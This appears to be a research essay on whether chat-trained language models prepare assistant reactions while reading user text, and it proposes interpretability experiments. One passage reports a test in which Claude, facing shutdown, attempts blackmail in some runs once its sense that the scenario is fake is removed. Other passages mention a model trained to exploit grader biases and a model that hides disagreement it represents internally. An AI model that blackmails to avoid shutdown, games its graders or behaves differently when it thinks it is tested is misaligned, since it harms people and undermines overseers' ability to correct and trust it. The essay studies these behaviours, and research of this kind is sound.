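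The words in the message may also trigger related words directly. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier studies of emotion circuits in language models all used texts with explicit emotion words, so the circuits might detect words such as "devastated" rather than emotional meaning. The bereavement messages avoid the reaction words themselves, but a phrase such as "my late grandmother" is strongly associated with grief. Association may explain why these particular words appear, but it doesn't easily explain why the base model showed them less, since that model must have learned the same association in pretraining.

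The behavior comes closest to planning when the user's message doesn't determine the answer. If the user asks for an animal, for example, understanding the request isn't enough to settle which one. The researchers found the answer the model went on to give at or near the top of the readout before the assistant's turn, so the model had apparently begun to choose by then.

One objection is that a request for an animal might activate several typical animals, and the model later names the most typical one. In the word-list experiment, "shark" alone brought "whale" and "fish" into the readout. The base model should have learned the typical animals just as well, but its own answer usually ranked lower during the message.

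A more serious difficulty is that the user asked the model to think of something. Claude can hold a concept in mind on request while it copies a sentence, and it may be following an instruction in the same way here. If so, the result shows that the model can carry out the assistant's task while it processes the user's text, but not that it chooses parts of its reply in advance without being asked.

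The readout also can't fully determine the answer if the answer varies between runs. A model's states while reading a message are the same every time it reads that message in the same context. If it names a tiger in one run and an elephant in another, the difference must have arisen after the message, when the software picked the tokens of the reply.

In a related case, a game with choices A and B, nobody told the model to think of anything. Nanda notes that at the full stop ending the user's turn, Claude represented whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Nanda sees no good reason for the model to represent this decision there if it were only predicting the next token. The decision is closer to a plan than "danger" is, because it concerns what the assistant should do. However, the message supplied both strategies, so the model only had to work out which one applied.

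Gurnee and colleagues also refer to earlier evidence that post-trained models store the assistant's intended response on user tokens more than base models do. Two earlier results point in that direction, but both concern the very end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues' probes did better on chat models than on base models. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that states at the last prompt token can predict which traits a prompt will bring out in the reply. The 2026 paper uses the same position to predict which system prompts will bring back a trained behaviour, because a state there reflects the whole prompt and none of the reply.

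By the end of the prompt, the model has normally read the assistant's label and can tell who speaks next. A prediction from that position therefore doesn't show whether the model began preparing its reply before the user finished. The withheld answer and the Tylenol example are better evidence of earlier preparation because the readouts come from the user's words.

### Whether the reply depends on these states

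None of these readouts shows that the reply depends on the representations they detect. Testing this would require removing the representation of "danger" or "sorry" at the user's tokens alone and comparing the replies, which no reported experiment does. There is reason to doubt the dependence, because the base model wrote similar replies even though these words were usually lower in its readout during the message. A model can evidently work out the danger during its own turn, using attention to retrieve "8000 mg" from the message. The post-trained model might do the same even though it has already represented the danger.

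Some experiments come close to showing that assistant reactions or answers appear during the user's text. Claude names a concept that researchers inject during the user's turn, so states on user tokens can affect a reply, but the researchers supplied that concept. Nanda's experiment with Qwen's four Chinese tokens started from words that the model had produced itself. In the chat prompts, steering against those tokens at both the final punctuation of the user's message and the formatting tokens after it changed the replies, but steering at any single position did not. The tokens concerned the meaning of an ambiguous sentence, so this is evidence about understanding. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the user's text from that of the start of the assistant's turn.

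In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed an assessment that Claude had formed while reading. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a test scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The readout contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of the shutdown. Without intervention, Claude stated in its reasoning in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", Claude stated this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

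The removal covered every token, including those of Claude's own reasoning. Nanda points out that the removal may have changed Claude's later actions simply by stopping it from writing that the scenario was a test. The experiment shows that these representations matter somewhere in the process, but not whether they matter while the model is reading the emails.

### Self-monitoring on the assistant's turn

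Post-training also changes what appears in the J-space while the assistant is speaking. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply for it, committing it to the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after "Option A" or "Option B".

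"BUT" was much weaker when the forced choice was the one Claude preferred. It was also much weaker after a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, and after text that gave someone else an obviously wrong preference, such as a cost-of-living campaigner wanting food to cost more. General surprise is therefore an unlikely explanation, because a wrong capital should be surprising too. The base model showed "BUT" much less when the forced choice went against Claude's preference. However, this comparison is limited because Claude's preferences may themselves come from post-training, and the forced choice may not have conflicted with anything in the base model.

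Claude almost never voiced the objection. It went on to argue for the forced option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in another 11%. When the forced statement was a factual error or got another person's preference wrong, Claude defended it only 3% of the time. So the model can represent a conflict with its own preferences without showing it in the text it writes.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, or gave it long conversations in which the assistant had gradually drifted out of character. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the label that opened the assistant's turn. They didn't rank high when the system prompt simply told the model that it was Claude, and they never did in the base model on the same conversations. The word "disclaimer" didn't occur in any of the transcripts.

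The last experiment returned to thought suppression. The model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the prompts used here, the concept entered the readout in nearly every trial, in both models. The readout also contained words for failure:

| Word in the readout, when told not to think of the concept | Post-trained model | Base model |
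|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% of trials | 17% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% |

Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Dehaene and colleagues had proposed looking for signs of error monitoring, and they regard this result as similar. Gurnee and colleagues are more tentative, because the words might be a response to the instruction itself. The design can't rule this out, because suppression failed almost every time, leaving hardly any successful trials, in which "damn" should have been absent if it reflected error monitoring. In stories, people who try not to think of something usually fail, and a model could learn that association without monitoring anything. The 30% in the base model suggests that pretraining had already taught it something like this association.

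These experiments also bear on loss masking, which may free the model's states from predicting the next word on the user's text but not on the assistant's turn. If chat training also produces the assistant's appraisals on its own turn, masking can't fully explain the reactions on user text. Chat training may make such appraisals more active everywhere. Thought suppression is a weak test of this, though, because copying a known sentence takes little computation and leaves room for other content.

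### The assistant as one character among others

Dehaene and colleagues call the addition of the assistant's perspective one of the paper's most arresting results. They think the base model already makes information widely available but doesn't seem to monitor itself, and that post-training adds the monitoring. Other research suggests that the assistant is less special than this implies.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged a model's states over its replies to get a vector for each role, then looked for the directions in which the vectors differed most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as consultant and analyst. The default assistant was close to the consultant and analyst end. Along the other main directions, it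 was somewhere in the middle of the roles.

Much of this structure comes from pretraining. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. When they steered two base models towards the assistant's end, the models more often completed phrases like "My job is to" with descriptions of helpful human occupations, such as therapist or consultant. So post-training seems to build the assistant largely from characters that the base model already represents.

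Emotions show a similar overlap. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues found in 2026 that a model uses the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. This makes some readouts on user text ambiguous, because "grief" could belong to any of them. The Tylenol example is less ambiguous because the user is relieved, so any alarm would be someone else's.

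Both findings are compatible with a special role for the assistant. They concern the directions a model uses to represent a character, while the comparison with the base model concerns when the assistant's appraisals become active. A model could represent the assistant with the same directions as any other character and still activate the assistant's appraisals during other people's turns. The role-play experiment is some evidence for this. If the assistant were just the character the model happens to be playing, we would not expect a model playing a demon to represent its next reply as "fictional".

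Lu and colleagues averaged the chat model's states over its replies and didn't examine the user's tokens, so their results can't settle whether the assistant's reactions appear during the user's text. They did find that the user's latest message predicts where the reply will fall between the assistant and other characters, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation. But they made this prediction from a separate model's representation of the message, which shows that the text contains the information but doesn't establish whether the chat model uses it before its own turn.

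Their results also make the bereavement messages harder to interpret. When users disclosed emotional vulnerability, the models tended to move away from the assistant's end, whereas practical questions kept them near it. The bereavement messages combine a loss with a practical question, so they could move the models either way. "Sorry" in the readout may therefore come from a sympathetic human character that the model learned in pretraining as much as from the assistant. Telling the two apart would require a reaction that the assistant has and an ordinary sympathetic person doesn't, and the bereavement set contains no such word.

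## What would show that a model uses user text and assistant text differently

The claim that a chat model uses the user's part of a conversation in a special way is about what the model does with the concepts active there. A readout shows only which concepts are active, so more readouts of "sorry" or "danger" would not settle the question. The claim is also easy to confuse with a claim about how much effort the model spends, and that second claim is false for most models.

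### Equal arithmetic, different uses

A standard transformer can't use more steps on one speaker's words than on the other's, because it processes every token in a fixed number of steps, as Gurnee and colleagues note. Attention takes slightly more computation late in a text, where there are more earlier positions to draw on. The software can also skip scoring the vocabulary at user tokens, where no prediction is needed, but that step comes after all the layers.

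The exceptions are systems that vary the amount of computation from token to token. In these systems, one could count the operations on each speaker's text. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that adding adaptive computation to an already trained model can change its safety behaviour considerably. One adaptive system built on Qwen gave harmful responses in 89.8% of cases on a test of dangerous requests, compared with 38.7% for its reference model.

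In an ordinary transformer, a role asymmetry can therefore only be a difference in what the processing is for. To measure it, researchers could make a small change to the model's state at one position in a text x with role label r. Let N be the resulting change in the prediction of the next token, and R the change in the next reply after the text, both measured as shifts in predicted probabilities. The share of the effect that goes to the reply is then

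share(x, r) = R / (R + N)

If this share differs between the two labels for the same text, the model has a role asymmetry. (Rofin and colleagues used a similar ratio, Q, but it counts the effect on all later predictions.) A base model may already have some asymmetry, because it was trained on many transcripts in which one speaker asks and the other answers. The claim is that chat training increases the asymmetry.

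Chat training could make a model use user text and assistant text differently by adding reply-related content to its states on user text. If those states have room for both, the model could still predict the user's words as well as before. The new content could instead displace that prediction, as we would expect if post-training makes the model use user tokens for the assistant's thoughts. The model should get worse at predicting what users write only if the new content displaces that prediction.

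### Predicting what the user writes

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models called UserLMs to write the user's side of a conversation, and compared them with ordinary base and chat models. They measured perplexity on real user messages:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token))

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 26 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 26 equally likely tokens. The messages came from two collections of conversations, WildChat and PRISM.

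| Model | Perplexity on WildChat | Perplexity on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.68 | 84.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 26.08 | 35.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 89.98 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 26.19 | 40.25 |
| UserLM 8B | 5.60 | 14.92 |

The chat models did much better than the base models, the opposite of what displacement predicts, but the comparison isn't a fair test. Naous and colleagues gave the chat models instructions on how users write, and chose the wording that gave the lowest perplexity on separate data. The base models may also have struggled with the format. On WildChat, the larger base model did far worse than the smaller one, although larger models normally predict text better.

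Another result from the same study fits displacement better. At both sizes, UserLMs that started from a base model predicted user text better than those that started from a chat model. Among those that started from chat models, the 8B version had a higher perplexity (27.25) than the 1B version (18.45). Chat training seems to have made the models worse at predicting user text, an effect that further training on a million examples did not fully reverse. Naous and colleagues suggest this is because the synthetic data used to train assistants is unlike what users write.

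Chat models are also bad at writing the user's turn. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 chat models answer a question and then write the user's next turn. Another language model judged whether that turn was a genuine follow-up to the answer. When the models always picked their most likely token, most of them almost never wrote a genuine follow-up. Qwen models usually repeated the original question, gpt-oss models restated the answer, and GLM-4.7 often went on planning as the assistant.

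The models showed some of this ability under other conditions. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B's rate on school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 22%. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer raised GLM-4.7's rate from 1% to 55%, because the model then asked for the rest. The study did not include base models, so it can't show that chat training caused the low rates.

One of its experiments counts against a simple link between masking and poor user turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 5,000 examples of longer conversations, with the loss only on the assistant's turns. When the model then wrote the user's turns, its rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on a test of instruction following and from 2% to 46% on expert science questions. Its earlier failures may therefore have reflected a lack of long conversations in its training data.

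Even if a fair comparison found that chat models predict user text worse, this would not establish displacement, because chat training could weaken a model's knowledge of how users write without replacing it with anything. A better test would remove the reaction and check whether the model's predictions improve. If "dangerous" displaces information about the user's next word at "is" in the Tylenol message, removing the lens vector for "dangerous" there should make the model better at predicting "gone", and removing an equally strong unrelated concept should not.

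A recovery could also happen simply because the lens vector for "dangerous" promotes that word, so removing the vector removes a competing prediction. Researchers could check this by training a new probe to predict the user's next word from the middle layers. If the probe does equally well on the base and chat models, the chat model still has the information and only its route to the output has changed.

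### The same words under both labels

User messages and assistant replies differ in style and content, so a fair comparison needs identical text under both labels. G. and Lindsey (2026) come closest to this in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its next-token prediction over many options and low when the prediction concentrates on a few. They gave Llama-3.1-70B replies that it and four other chat models had written to 20 questions. Each reply appeared as an assistant turn, as a user turn and without any chat format.

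The chat version of Llama was more confident when the same text had the assistant's label, and more confident on its own text than on other models' text. The base version treated its chat counterpart's text like any other text, and the format affected the base version only modestly. So after chat training, the model processes the same words differently depending on the label.

Training changes where the pattern appears as well as how strong it is. In OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released versions from several training stages, supervised fine-tuning made the model more confident on its own text than on other models' text, but only under the assistant's label. The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, extended this difference in confidence to the user's label and to plain text. Reinforcement learning then increased the difference, mostly outside the assistant's turn.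 Comparing only a base model with a finished model would not show these changes.

Entropy measures how confident a prediction is, not whether the states on user text serve a later reply. To test for that, one could put the same messages under both labels in both models and measure how often a reaction concept ranks in the lens's top ten. The following numbers are invented and give the percentage of tokens at which this happens:

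| | User label | Assistant label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Base model | 9 | 6 | 3 |

On text with the user's label, the post-trained model shows the concept 21 points more often than the base model. But it also shows it 6 points more often under the assistant's label, so chat training has made such reactions more common everywhere. The part specific to the user's label is the difference of differences:

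(30 − 12) − (9 − 6) = 18 − 3 = 15

Every message appears in all four conditions, so researchers can calculate this figure for each message and then average. If the figure had a standard deviation of 20 points across messages, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 9 to 21 with 40 messages. With ten messages, the size of Gurnee and colleagues' danger set, it would run from about 1 to 29.

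The result can depend on the scale. If the base model's figures were 3 and 1, the difference of differences would be 16, which looks like a slightly stronger effect. But the user's label would triple the rate in the base model and multiply it by only 2.5 in the post-trained one. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data.

Researchers also have to choose the texts carefully. An assistant would be unlikely to write "I took 8000 mg and all my pain is gone", so a model might react to the oddness rather than to the label. A recipe or a short news report could come from either speaker. The texts should be written by people, because G. and Lindsey found that a chat model also processes its own writing differently from another model's. The base model needs a few earlier turns of conversation to learn what the labels mean.

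### Changing a reaction on the user's words

A positive result from this design would show that the label changes which concepts are active. Pre-caching also implies that the reply depends on those concepts, which this result would not show. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its definition of planning. A feature at a given position must encode a future token, and removing the feature there must affect the later text.

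For the Tylenol message, researchers would remove "dangerous" and related concepts from the states on the user's words, let all later states change in response, and count the warnings in the reply. They would compare this with removing an unrelated concept of the same strength. They would also check that the model could still state the dose, to make sure the edit hadn't damaged its memory of the message.

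If the warnings stayed, the result would be hard to interpret, because attention lets the model look up "8000 mg" again during its reply. Researchers could block attention from the label and the reply to the dose. If the model still gave the warning, some other part of the message must carry the assessment, and removing "dangerous" from that part should make the warning disappear. Researchers could also add "dangerous" to the message with the safe dose of 1000 mg. If the model then gave an unnecessary warning, that would show that a reaction on the user's words is enough to change the reply.

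G. and Lindsey have already changed stored states on user tokens. They gave Llama-3.1-70B an open-ended request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sometimes wrote the start of its answer ("Haggis is"). They then asked the model whether someone else had written that opening. Before it answered, they replaced the keys and values (the information that attention reads from earlier positions) stored at the user's tokens with those from a prompt that asked about haggis directly.

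In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected a supplied opening, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the opening had been supplied. After the replacement, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse replacement raised the probability the model gave that its own freely chosen answers had been supplied. This happened in all eight areas tested, at least at some timings.

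G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic on the user's tokens and compares it with what it wrote. But the replacement states come from a message that contains the word "haggis", so they may simply indicate that the user asked for haggis, which would make the answer unsurprising. The experiment shows that states on user tokens can change a judgement made much later, but not that they contained a plan. A sharper version would change only the lens vector for the topic.

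To test whether the model treats the two roles differently, researchers would repeat any such edit on the same text labeled as the assistant's, followed by the same request. If removing the stored assessment "dangerous" affects the next reply equally in both cases, the model uses such assessments in its replies regardless of who wrote the text.

### Moving the request

Another test is to put the request before or after the text it refers to. Suppose a user sends a passage about a harbour town and asks which country the town is in, and the passage doesn't name the country. If the request comes first, the model can look for the answer while it reads the passage. If the request comes last, the model's states on the passage can't depend on it, so the readout there must be the same whatever the user asks.

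When the request comes after the passage, the lens shows the model's default response to the passage, which gives an exact baseline. Anything extra that appears when the request comes first is due to the request. The word "dangerous" in the Tylenol readout was a default response, because the request came later.

Gurnee and colleagues ran half of this design. They put each of their two questions before the same passage, and words such as "adjective" appeared mainly when the question called for them. The remaining half would be to put the same questions after the passage and record how many tokens the model needs before the answer appears.

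A difference between the two orders would show preparation but not role asymmetry. A base model may also look for the answer when it reads a question before a passage, because in ordinary text an answer often follows. To test for role asymmetry, both orders would need the same comparison of labels and models as before. The request also shouldn't contain words closely associated with the answer, since these could prime the model.

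### The tokens between the message and the reply

All these tests face the problem that a model might prepare its reply after the user's last word but before its own first word. Chat software inserts several tokens there. In one common template described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a marker closes the user's message, then another marker and the word "assistant" open the reply. At these tokens, the model can already use the whole message, and the template has identified the assistant as the next speaker by the time the reply begins.

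The template tokens that label each turn are also a convenient place for the model to prepare its reply. The template fixes most of them, so the model needs little capacity to predict them, and developers often leave them out of the loss. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with no loss on user instructions or control tokens. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) describes training on the user's words as well as the replies, but not on the template tokens. The argument that leaving tokens out of the loss frees capacity for the reply therefore applies to template tokens at least as well as to the user's words.

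Research on refusal suggests that chat template tokens affect a model's behavior. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) took models trained on another model's chat-formatted answers and gave them harmful requests with different parts of the template removed. The trained models' safety fell especially far below that of their base models when the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn were missing. The effect of removing the role tags varied by model, and no single part of the template explained the loss of safety.

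This is only indirect evidence about where a model decides to refuse. A missing marker also makes the input unfamiliar, which could weaken a refusal the model had begun to prepare during the message. Recognising a harmful request is also different from deciding to refuse it, a distinction *SafeDepth* draws too. A model could recognise the harm while reading the user's words and decide to refuse only at the label.

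Other content can clearly be active at the start of a reply without any cue in the user's message. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that grade its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout there even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version without this training.

The same problem affects evidence that models choose a topic in advance. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, and the chat version of Llama settled on the same topic far more often than the base version. When they started the chat model's answer with a different topic, it became less confident in the rest of the answer, while the base model became more confident. The chat model may have chosen a topic before its first word, but an unusual topic could also lower its confidence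 without any plan. Even if the model did plan, it could have done so at the label.

Researchers who summarise readouts over a whole turn should report results for the user's words, the final punctuation and the template tokens separately, because the best rank in the turn could come from any of them.

It is harder to tell which states the reply depends on. Suppose that researchers run the messages with 8000 mg and 1000 mg, then exchange only the reaction concepts between the two runs, either on the user's words or on the template tokens. They hold the other group of tokens at its original values. The possible results are:

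| Exchange on the user's words changes the reply | Exchange on the template tokens changes the reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The reply reads the reaction directly from the message |
| No | Yes | The reply depends on a reaction at the label |
| Yes | Yes | The reply uses both |
| No | No | The model works out the danger again, or the edit missed the relevant states |

The second result leaves open whether the reaction at the label came from the reaction on the user's words or was computed at the label from the dose. To find out, researchers would swap the reaction on the user's words again, this time letting the swap affect the template tokens. If the reply changes, the reaction passes from the message through the label to the reply, which would still count as using the user's words for the reply. If the reply doesn't change, the preparation happens at the label,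 and the readouts during the message are a by-product.

### Training twins with and without loss on user text

None of these tests shows whether loss masking causes an asymmetry. For that, researchers would need to train two copies of a base model on the same conversations in the same order, and change only the weight w on the user's words in the loss:

L = w × (loss on user tokens) + (loss on assistant tokens)

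When w = 0, the user's words are masked from the training loss, and when w = 1, they count fully. If masking lets the model use its states on user text for the assistant's purposes, then raising w should make reaction concepts less common in those states and make the model better at predicting what users write.

Researchers have trained such models, but their aim was to compare benchmark scores. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) varied the loss weights on the prompt and response across five language models and three training datasets. A low to moderate weight on the prompt, with a moderate to high weight on the response, worked best. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), two versions of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same 30,000 examples. The version trained with loss on the prompts averaged 39.4, and the version trained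 without it averaged 38.7.

These results give no sign that masking helps a model by freeing capacity for its replies, but they are weak evidence against an asymmetry. The loss on prompts may help for other reasons, such as providing more text to learn from, and a model with spare capacity could represent the assistant's reactions with or without that loss. The Llama model had also been through chat training before the comparison, so both versions may have started with the same asymmetry.

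*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) contains a method that would make the experiment more informative. Its response tuning leaves the user's messages out of the training data altogether, so the model learns only from replies. Together with the myopic training that Wu and colleagues used, this gives four versions to compare:

| Training | Loss on the user's words | How the reply's loss can affect processing of user text |
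|---|---|---|
| Full loss | Yes | Through the states on user text and through shared weights |
| Masked loss | No | Through the states on user text and through shared weights |
| Masked loss, gradient blocked from reply to message | No | Only through shared weights |
| Replies only | No user text | Only through shared weights |

If reactions appear on user text mainly with masked loss, masking is probably responsible. If they are equally common with full loss, they can develop even when the model is trained to predict user text. If they also appear in the model trained only on replies, they can't come from learning to prepare states on user messages, because its training data contained no user messages. They would then most likely come from the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues described.

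### Results that would decide the question

To show that chat training makes a model treat user and assistant text differently, researchers would need two results. First, when identical text is labeled as the user's or the assistant's, the label would have to change the assistant's reactions more in the post-trained model than in the base model. Second, editing those reactions on the user's words would have to change the reply more than matched controls do, and more than the same edit does under the assistant's label. The difference between the edit's effects under the two labels should also be larger after chat training. To attribute the asymmetry to masking, researchers would also need the twin models to differ in the expected direction.

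To show that reacting to user text has displaced predicting it, researchers would also need to find that the chat model predicts user text worse than its base model in a fair comparison, and that removing the reactions improves its predictions again. Without both results, the model may have learned to react to user text while still predicting it.

The claim would be wrong for a given model if reactions were equally common under both labels and had the same effect on later replies. It would also be wrong if edits to the user's words left the reply unchanged even when the model couldn't look up the relevant fact again, provided that the same edits at the label did change the reply. If edits at the label didn't change it either, the lens might have missed the states that affect the reply. If the label affects the readouts but the edits don't affect the reply, the model represents the two speakers'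 words differently without using them differently.
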